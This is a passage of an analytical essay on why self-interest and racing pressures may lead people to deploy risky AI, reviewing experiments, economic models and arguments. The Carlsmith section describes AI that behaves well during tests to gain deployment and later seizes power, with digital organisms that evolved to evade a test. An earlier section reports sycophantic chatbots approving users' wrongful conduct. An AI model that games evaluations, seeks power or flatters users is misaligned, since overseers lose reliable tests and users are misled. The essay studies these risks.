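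Köbis and colleagues add that cheating could grow simply because delegation becomes more common, even if each request is no more dishonest than before. They concede that machines may leave more evidence than human agents do, which could help auditors. That evidence is useful only if someone keeps the records and has a reason to read them.

### Experiments in which people cooperated more through machines

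Other researchers found that people were more generous when a machine acted for them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019), 96 Americans played a ten-round driving game in groups of four. When their simulated car stopped, each player decided whether to turn on the air conditioning. As in the bay with ten boats, each player gained by turning it on, but all of them did better if everyone left it off. Half the players decided in the moment, and the other half programmed a self-driving car beforehand. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

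The experiments had 1,225 volunteers in total, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The effect also appeared in an abstract version of the game. Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that people who consider their choices in advance care more about fairness, whereas people who decide from moment to moment become "more driven by self-interest". If he is right, deciding in advance matters more than using a machine.

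In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used a game that resembles the problem of preventing a shared disaster. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player may put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 by the end, players keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything. Giving 2 units every round is a fair share and leaves a player with 20.

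Twelve groups of people played for themselves, and eight of them (67%) reached the target. In another 15 groups, each player first chose one of five programs to play for them. Three of the programs always gave 0, 2 and 4 units respectively, one gave only when the others had been giving enough, and one gave only when they had not. The players saw how the programs behaved, but the researchers labelled the programs with letters and said nothing about fairness. Thirteen of these groups (87%) reached the target. In eight more groups, the players set up their own programs, and seven groups (88%) reached it.

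The success rates come from a small number of groups. If two more of the human groups had succeeded, their rate would have been 83% and the difference would nearly have disappeared. The players' choices are stronger evidence than the success rates because 90 players picked a program. Fewer of them chose the program that gave nothing, and more chose the one that always gave the maximum, than the researchers' model predicted from earlier human play.

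Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the result to commitment. People who play for themselves often signal good intentions in the first round, then wait to see whether others will pay. They stop giving when they get angry at others for holding back or fear that others will. A program chosen at the start can't be provoked or give in to temptation halfway through. But players' winnings were less equal when they used programs, and most said they would rather play for themselves next time. Of 16 mixed groups of three people and three programs, 11 succeeded, hardly better than groups of people alone.

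Fernández Domingos and colleagues mention an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine as when they dealt with a person, and a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present. Both concern people who face a machine, not people who act through one. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* examines how people respond when someone else delegates. Participants scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour when the other person had chosen to let a language model decide, and 0.55 when a model had taken over at random. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the choice to delegate did not measurably make others less prosocial.

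### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. The first is how much room delegation had to improve behavior. About 95% of the people who reported their own dice rolls were honest, which left little to improve, while a third of the human groups in the fund game failed.

The temptations also differed. A participant who lies about a die knows he is lying, and it is mainly shame that stops him, so anything that dulls the shame will produce more lies. A player who keeps his money in the fund game breaks no rule. He holds back mostly because he fears that others won't give, or is irritated when they don't, and having to choose a program in advance shields him from both feelings. Delegation could therefore reduce shame and fear in the same person, and whether he behaves worse would depend on which had been guiding his behavior.

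The fund game also differs from the bay because self-interest can favor paying. Suppose the fund is 2 units short in the last round, nobody else will pay, and a player has 20 left. If he pays, he keeps 18 for certain. If he doesn't, he has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 20, which is worth 2 on average, so a purely selfish player would pay. The ten boat owners never face such a choice, since each extra net benefits its owner whatever the others do. Success in the fund game may thus reflect better coordination as well as more generosity, and it is weak evidence about cases where selfishness and the common good conflict. The air-conditioning game is a closer match to the bay, and there too advance programming made people more cooperative.

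Deciding in advance may make people fairer even without a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite further work by de Melo in which people who only wrote down beforehand what they would do in each possible situation became as fair as people who programmed an agent. If so, the effect should disappear when the owner of an AI stops deciding in advance. Someone who tells a program to give 2 units every round has chosen a policy that he can examine and defend, whereas someone who tells an AI to raise revenue has set a goal and left the policy to the machine, which looks much more like the dial.

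### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI can also affect how people behave by advising them, without acting for them. A friend who says you owe your sister an apology is a small check on selfishness, and many people now take such questions to a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of sycophantic chatbots, which flatter or agree with users too readily.

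The researchers first gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 questions and statements and counted how often each model approved of what the user had done or planned. On average, the models approved 49% more often than people did. About 2,000 of the items came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. The human rate is zero because of this selection, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between models and people in general. Still, a model that sides with the writer half the time on such posts is a poor judge. One writer had hung his rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit said he should have taken it home, but GPT-4o called his intention to clean up commendable,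 according to the news site The Decoder.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people recalled one of their own real quarrels and discussed it with a chatbot in a live eight-turn conversation. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to approve about as often as commercial products do, and another to be critical.

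Participants who got approval felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones, or about half a point on a seven-point scale in the real ones. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval. One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view.

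A label warning that an AI wrote a reply wouldn't help much. In one experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers therefore have little reason to reduce flattery, and that training on users' ratings has probably increased it already. Users like hearing that they are right, and companies that tune their models to win customers supply it. Neither wants to damage a friendship, but together they impose an externality on the sister who never gets her apology.

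The experiments, all in the United States, asked people soon after a single conversation what they would do, and did not check whether they later apologised. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. That makes it hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. If criticism did have an effect, a chatbot willing to criticise could make people behave better than they would unaided, but it would be at a commercial disadvantage because customers prefer chatbots that flatter them.

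### Models that keep the money

Selfishness can come from the model as well as the user. Many newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado found that these models share less in economic games than models that answer immediately.

Step-by-step calculation could lead a model to act selfishly. Suppose four players have 10 euros each and may put any of it into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among them. If all four put in everything, each ends up with 20 euros. But each euro a player puts in returns only 50 cents to him, so a player who keeps his 10 while the others give everything ends up with 25. A model that works out its own best move will keep the money. A model that answers quickly may fall back on the habits of fairness common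 in the human writing it learned from, though this explanation is a guess.

If an owner asks such a model to negotiate and says nothing about fairness, it may bargain harder than he would have, without his choosing that. He could ask it to be generous, but most people probably won't think to, and those who do will notice that generosity costs them money.

Li and Shirado's result doesn't mean that more reasoning always makes a model selfish. In the fund game, the player who was 2 units short of the target would have contributed the rest if he had done the calculation. Better calculation helps when cooperation benefits each party, as it did in that game, but does harm when cooperation benefits only the group as a whole, as in the bay.

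## Why people may deploy an AI they think could cause a catastrophe

Premise 4, that the people who decide on deployment bear little of the risk, seems least plausible for the worst disasters. A developer who releases an AI that kills everyone dies too, so she gains nothing, whereas the boat owner in the bay at least gets his fish. A small model shows how the premise could still be true.

### The private and the social calculation

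Suppose the developer gains an amount b by deploying an AI, which then causes a catastrophe with probability p. She values her own loss in that catastrophe at v. If she considers only herself, she deploys when

b > p·v

Everyone else's loss, V, is also a cost to society, but she leaves it out.

Suppose a self-interested person would gain $1 million by deploying an AI that she thinks has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and she values her own life at $10 million. Her expected loss is $100,000, a tenth of her gain, so she deploys it. If 8 billion other people value their lives as she does, their expected loss is $800 trillion. She would accept any risk below 10%, whereas someone who counted everybody's losses, and assumed that only she benefited, would refuse any risk above about one in 80 billion.

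She may also think that other developers will cause the catastrophe anyway, with probability q. Her AI then makes a difference only if they don't, so the risk she adds is p(1 − q). If q is 50%, her expected loss falls to $50,000. If q is 95%, she would deploy even an AI that was certain to kill everyone, because it would add only five percentage points to her risk of death, a cost of $500,000 against a gain of $1 million. Several developers can reason like this at once, and then q is high mainly because they all believe it is. (Models of races between developers add that rivalry can raise p as well.)

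The model's most serious omission is the benefits to other people. Society gains from deployment if everyone's benefits together exceed p(v + V), which in the example comes to about $100,000 per person. A slightly better chatbot isn't worth that much to most people, but an AI that cured cancer or doubled incomes might be. A developer who ignores other people's losses also ignores their gains, so she could be too cautious with an AI that would do a lot of good but earn her little.

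The model also leaves out lawsuits, prison and disgrace, which make a gamble less attractive if it can fail without killing everyone. It omits future generations too, whose loss would add to V. Ten million dollars is a common estimate of the value Americans put on their lives when they face small risks, but it is a poor guide to large risks, since few people would accept certain death for any sum.

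Self-interested people give strangers less weight than themselves, but in the model they give strangers none. In the example, a developer who cared about each stranger even two-billionths as much as herself would refuse to deploy if she multiplied that concern by 8 billion, but people rarely do this. They tend to care about humanity's survival as one thing among several, alongside their children and their work, so a large personal gain can still outweigh a 1% risk to humanity.

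### Grace's two examples

Katja Grace argues in *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022) that people may have incentives to deploy an AI even if they know it might wipe out humanity. She is responding to people who think hardly anyone would deploy one knowing that.

In one example, a researcher can either deploy the largest model yet or try to call off the project. He thinks that models will threaten humanity once they reach some unknown size, and that there is a 1% chance this model is large enough. He values the future of humanity a great deal, but less than ten times as much as his career. A 1% risk to humanity's future therefore matters less to him than a tenth of his career, and calling off the project would set his career back by more than that.

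In the other, more ordinary example, someone who needs a lawyer can pay $100 for an AI or $10,000 for a human. She believes that AI lawyers have bad motives and that humanity is slowly losing power as resources pass to systems like them, and this bothers her. But her one case makes almost no difference, and she won't spend an extra $9,900 to avoid using an AI. Unlike the researcher, who takes a noticeable risk once, she takes a negligible risk that many other people are also taking.

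Grace adds that people have even less reason to hold back if they expect others to go ahead. If everyone believes that dangerous systems will be used widely enough to destroy humanity anyway, then even people who would never deploy one if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to do so.

She expects such situations to be common if advanced AI is in fact dangerous. The disaster might come decades after the decisions that led to it. People usually care much less about future strangers than about themselves today, and many say they don't value humanity's survival for its own sake. An AI with slightly wrong goals may also serve its owner well at first. A system that aggressively maximises coal production is good for a mining company until it gains enough resources and control to mine on a destructive scale.

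This argument is about incentives, and Grace offers little evidence of how people behave when they face such a choice. She points out that people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer people who would benefit more from it. But many people who never give to charity would refuse to do anything that might kill a stranger, and in the dice experiments most people who reported their own rolls passed up money rather than tell a harmless lie. Her lawyer example is more convincing, because the client is unlikely to feel that she is doing anything wrong.

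### Why developers may release a system that passes its tests

Grace's researcher knows what he is risking, but real developers will often be less sure. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) explains how they might release a dangerous system that seems safe. Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned AI that makes plans and understands how gaining power would help it carry them out. Human self-interest affects whether people release such a system.

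He takes seriously the objection that people don't usually keep using a technology they can't make safe. If planes regularly fell out of the sky, people wouldn't fly, and if cleaning robots sometimes killed the cat, companies would have trouble selling them. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

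Carlsmith worries more about AI systems that behave well enough to be useful but would seize power given the chance than about systems that misbehave openly. An AI with goals of its own could have a reason to behave well in tests, because deployment would give it more influence. The better it could predict how people would react, the fewer revealing mistakes it would make.

Even simple programs can evolve to beat a test. Carlsmith cites the computer scientist Charles Ofria's work with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying until it was over. When he randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to speed up only some of the time,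 so some of them passed.

In Carlsmith's account, whether developers deploy a system depends on what they believe about it and what they stand to gain or lose. Their beliefs depend partly on how hard they test it, and people who want to release a product have little reason to look hard for problems. They may want profit, power, prestige, a cure for a disease or the thrill of a discovery, or they may fear that a competitor will get there first. Developers can get some of these rewards even if the system is unsafe, since it could earn money for years before it does any harm.

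He compares the problem to climate change, in which emitters don't bear most of the damage they cause. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because the harm to an emitter is small and delayed, whereas a reckless developer might die soon. But one deployment may add only a little to the danger, and small risks accumulate. If a hundred developers each took an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

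None of this makes a disaster inevitable. Drug companies also compete to be first, but Carlsmith notes that this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of market forces, regulation and legal liability. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. These are subjective estimates for a chain of six claims, of which reckless deployment is only a part.

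### How much risk growth might be worth

The small model left out the benefits to others, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes central in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asks how much extinction risk a planner who counted everyone equally should accept in return for rapid growth. Everyone in his model shares the gains and the danger equally, so the size of the population doesn't affect the answer. A selfish person who expected an average share of the gains would make the same choice as the planner.

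Suppose that each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so a planner who weighs the two runs the AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to consumption, and the planner stops when it is worth ten times yearly consumption.

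How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. Under one common assumption, called log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The planner then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption has risen 55-fold, and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. Jones calls this result surprising in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, an account of the work from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

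The planner's choice changes if extra wealth loses its value faster. Economists measure how fast this happens with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. If it is 2, the planner stops using the AI after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. At that level of risk aversion, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the average American already has six-sevenths of the most that money could provide. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts using the AI at any level of risk aversion in Jones's examples.

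Jones also considers a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept. In the columns with lower mortality, AI halves the yearly death rate, so people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lower mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, lower mortality |
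|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If risk aversion is 2 or more, even infinite wealth doesn't justify much risk, because extra money adds less and less wellbeing. Longer life does justify substantial risk, because extra years directly offset the risk of death. As a planner gives future generations more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI doesn't reduce mortality, because more is at stake, but rises above 90% if AI halves mortality, because every later generation would live longer too.

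These figures aren't advice, since Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%, and he leaves out the option of reducing the risk by spending money on safety or by waiting. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people, although many people think extinction is worse. Other economic analyses have reached cautious conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and a large gamble is justified only if wellbeing can rise without limit. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) cites a later estimate by Jones that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI.

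### Bostrom's case from the standpoint of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives longer life even more importance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. He considers only the interests of people who exist now.

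Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same sum would give a limit of one in three.

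He then considers delaying the launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. In most of his calculations the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work progresses slowly. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, because the extra centuries then count for less, but it can favour an earlier launch if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

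Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. This assumption is more optimistic than Carlsmith's account, in which the most dangerous systems may be the ones that pass. Bostrom says that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

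The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose or less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. In Jones's model, poorer people would also take more risk. This complicates premise 4, because a careful government in a rich country might impose a delay that takes away dying people's only chance of survival. But most of the people deciding when to launch aren't dying, and they may have other motives, such as profit or glory.

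Critics disputed nearly every step of the argument. Several readers on the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. One reader adjusted the simplest model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, and reported that the results were very sensitive to the change. Bostrom answered that he doesn't think the narrow view is the whole truth, and that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and it limits what can be concluded from the 97% figure. Bostrom's own earlier work,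 which counted future generations, concluded that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

Some readers pointed out that average life expectancy doesn't show who dies. If superintelligence killed 97% of people and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people can expect now. Bostrom calculates when the average rises, but he doesn't claim that anyone should accept every gamble that raises it. Others thought medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would be a reason to wait longer.

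Another objection was that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls an aligned superintelligence. A defender replied that the economic reason for servitude disappears once machines do everything better than people. That reply does not address rulers who enjoy domination. Bostrom's main calculations also do not include outcomes worse than death.

Some people his argument should favour also resist it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, though at 58 he is well above the median age of the world's population. He fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

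### Whether selfishness is needed

Jones's planner isn't selfish, yet in some cases it accepts a risk above 90%, so an impartial person could also risk everyone's life. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, goes further, arguing that impartial people in AI companies are a danger in themselves.

AI Frontiers criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AI systems could feel, and could be happier than people on fewer resources, a total utilitarian might want to give them nearly all resources. AI Frontiers accepts that perhaps no utilitarians at AI companies want humanity to die out, but warns that they might have to choose between protecting human survival and keeping open the chance of a vast, happy population of AIs. In one scenario, the public votes to keep people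 in control, but employees who think AIs would govern better release them anyway.

The evidence is thin. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote TASRA, estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter to survive. He didn't base these estimates on a survey. AI Frontiers also points to two marriages, one of which has ended, and a formerly shared house that link people at the AI company Anthropic to founders of effective altruism, which it describes as utilitarian in spirit. These ties don't show what anyone would do in a crisis. Its quotations are stronger evidence. Asked about AI causing human extinction, the computer scientist Rich Sutton said that if humanity really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK." But AI Frontiers places him with the people who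 value intelligence for its own sake, not with the utilitarians.

Utilitarians can also have reason to be cautious. Nobody knows whether AI systems feel anything, and if they don't, a universe with only AI systems in it would contain no wellbeing. A utilitarian who is unsure about this has a very strong reason to keep humanity alive. Whether people with impartial ideals favor the gamble depends as much on their factual beliefs about AI minds as on those ideals.

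In this argument, self-interest means giving one's own family, firm or country more weight than everyone else. AI Frontiers recommends something similar as common sense, that people care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A developer who followed this advice might protect humanity from being replaced by AIs and still accept a risk to distant strangers to save her colleagues' jobs.

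### Whether developers' own lives restrain them

The small model already accounts for developers' wanting to live, which some people raise as an objection. The developer with $1 million to gain refuses any risk above 10%, so her wish to live protects everybody against large risks that she recognises. It does little against a 1% risk, or a 20% risk that she believes is 1%.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 forum post, Binder calculated that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a developer might be willing to release an AI with an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, but not one with a 15% chance. If a new technique reduces the chance from 15% to 8%, she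 will release the AI, and everyone else's risk will rise from zero to 8%.

Carlsmith notes that many people have risked their lives for glory, military victory, an ideology or a scientific discovery. He thinks some developers might knowingly accept a real risk of their own death if they considered it small and the reward great. Developers also can't stay entirely safe by holding back if competitors are likely to go ahead.

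Money is a fairly weak motive for deploying a dangerous AI, at least for people who are already very rich. If relative risk aversion is 2, a person who already consumes a hundred times as much as the average American would gain less than 0.2% more wellbeing from infinite wealth, and should refuse almost any risk of death to get it. The prospect of a longer life can be a stronger motive. A rich founder of 70 has little use for another billion dollars but would gain a great deal from a cure for ageing, and he might die before it arrives if AI is delayed for ten more years of safety work.

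## How rivalry between developers weakens safety

Competition makes it harder for a developer to stop when the risk looks too high, because her competitors may take the market while she waits. They have the same worry about her. Premise 5 is that this pressure penalises caution. In an AI race, the great value of arriving first tempts developers to spend less time or money on safety.

### A race that nobody wants to end in disaster

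Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever levels the other teams chose. If the winner's level is 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

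A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, which measures how much it minds losing to that rival on a scale from 0 to 1. When enmity is 0, the teams don't care who wins, so they all take every precaution. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, one is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, the other team could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5, so the other team would cut its precautions and win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.6. The other team could then win only by going below 0.3, which would be worth slightly less than 0.3, while letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. The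 other team no longer gains by overtaking, so the leader can stay at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

In general, if the lead is L, the enmity is e and the leader's safety level is s, the other team overtakes when

s − L > (1 − e)s, or s > L/e

so the leader can afford a safety level of L/e, or full safety if its lead is larger than the enmity. If enmity in the example rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If enmity stays at 0.5 but the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance of disaster is 80%. The stronger team wins in all these cases, as it would have done if both had taken every precaution. Rivalry changes only how carefully it builds the AI.

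More teams make the race more dangerous because they make it closer. If teams' capabilities are random and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second-best by an average of a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. At enmity 1, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

Less intuitively, the danger also rises when teams know about their rivals. Suppose the two teams choose their safety levels without knowing anyone's capability, including their own. At equal safety levels, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. At enmity 1, winning is worth the safety level and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains 0.01 times its safety level. It also loses 0.01 in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway,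 or 0.005 on average. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both capabilities. At enmity 0.5, two uninformed teams take every precaution, while two informed teams have a 42% chance of disaster on average. A team that knows it is slightly behind can win for certain with a small cut in safety, but a team that knows nothing only improves its odds a little.

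In the model, better information about how close the teams are makes the race worse on average. News that one team is far ahead calms the race, but news that the teams are close intensifies it, and close races are common enough that the second effect outweighs the first.

The model assumes that teams choose their safety level once, so they cannot respond to a rival who slows down. It also assumes that safety never helps a team win, though customers and regulators may prefer a safer product. The results also depend on how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, making skill matter more, two teams that knew nothing about either team's capabilities would choose full safety even at enmity 1.

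### People in a laboratory race

Real competitors move repeatedly and watch each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in that situation. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival companies in a race for "technological supremacy".

In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race ended with probability 0.2 after each round from the fifth onwards, so it lasted nine rounds on average and the players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units of money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Each round also paid a little, and Unsafe always paid more. It earned 2.4 units instead of 1 against a rival who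 chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe.

Playing unsafely could lead to a setback at the end, in which a player who won or tied lost everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the player had played unsafely times a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs of players. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in units, from a nine-round race.

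| What the players do | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always play unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One plays unsafe once, the other never | 109 for the first | 103 for the first | 99 for the first |

At the two higher risk levels, a pair that always played unsafe did much worse than a pair that never did. Yet a single unsafe move against a trusting rival won the whole prize at small risk, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

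The 338 players in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 56% when it was 60%, and 56% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they did not. Players' taste for gambling, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict how they played. The researchers added the 10% group after they saw that people were not behaving as their first model implied.

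The rival's previous choice mattered much more. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This is the experiment's clearest result, and it fits premise 5 well. It also suggests that one reckless company could lead others to take risks they would have preferred to avoid.

The evidence about players who fell behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. Chance would produce an effect at least this strong about 5% of the time in one version of the analysis, and about 11% in another that left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely to continue. Fernández Domingos and Han ran these analyses after their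 original predictions failed, and they warn that the results show associations, not causes. Earlier contest experiments, which they review, lend the idea some support, since people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win.

The rules also gave trailing players a reason to be reckless. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play unsafe every round, collect the higher payments and risk nothing unless he caught up. That may be realistic for a company close to bankruptcy, which has little left to lose, but less so for a company that is second in a growing market.

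The largest difference between the experiment and Armstrong's race is that an unsafe player in the experiment endangered only his own winnings. The results show that rivalry can lead people to gamble with their own money, but not whether it would lead them to gamble with other people's lives. A shared risk could make people more reckless, because others would bear part of the harm, or more careful, because many people dislike harming strangers.

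Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which more profitable strategies spread by imitation. When imitators paid close attention to profit, those who always played unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, those who started unsafe and then copied their rival did best, and at 90%, those who started safe and then copied did. But the simulation matched the real players' behavior best when profit had very little influence on which strategies spread, so it only loosely explains what people did.

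### Language models in the same race

Language models are cheaper than human players, so researchers might use them instead to study races among many companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and extended it to three, four and five players.

The researchers first checked whether the models understood the game. Models that could recite the rules often failed to keep track of the state of the race or calculate what a move was worth. Some models' later choices changed when the researchers supplied correct arithmetic or changed only the labels for the two moves, even though the game was the same. The researchers therefore warn against treating a plausible sequence of moves as evidence of strategy.

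Even models that played Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to the risk, to a rival's last move or to being behind. Adding players had no consistent effect, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes Armstrong's result that more teams mean more danger. Safe and Unsafe refer only to moves in the game, and a model that plays Safe may behave badly elsewhere. Because people run companies, the human results are for now better evidence about how companies behave.

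### When a shared danger slows the race and when it doesn't

Economists have recently returned to studying races in which a disaster harms everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It covers the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the model, each company decides how much of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. Slower research gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to AI that nobody fully understands. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them hope to earn. If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for a commercial prize, and a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

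| Who sets the pace | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds all three companies | 69 months | 6% |

Gan explains the gap by asking how much safer an extra month's delay must make things before a company accepts it. The measure is the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period. Under a single rule, the companies accept a delay that cuts the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which just makes up for getting their earnings a month later. A racing company wants a cut of at least

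N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the 0.25% monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3 percentage points, or 33 times as much. Waiting accounts for 0.25 points of it. Another 0.5 comes from the fact that each company counts only its own third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 comes from the contest.

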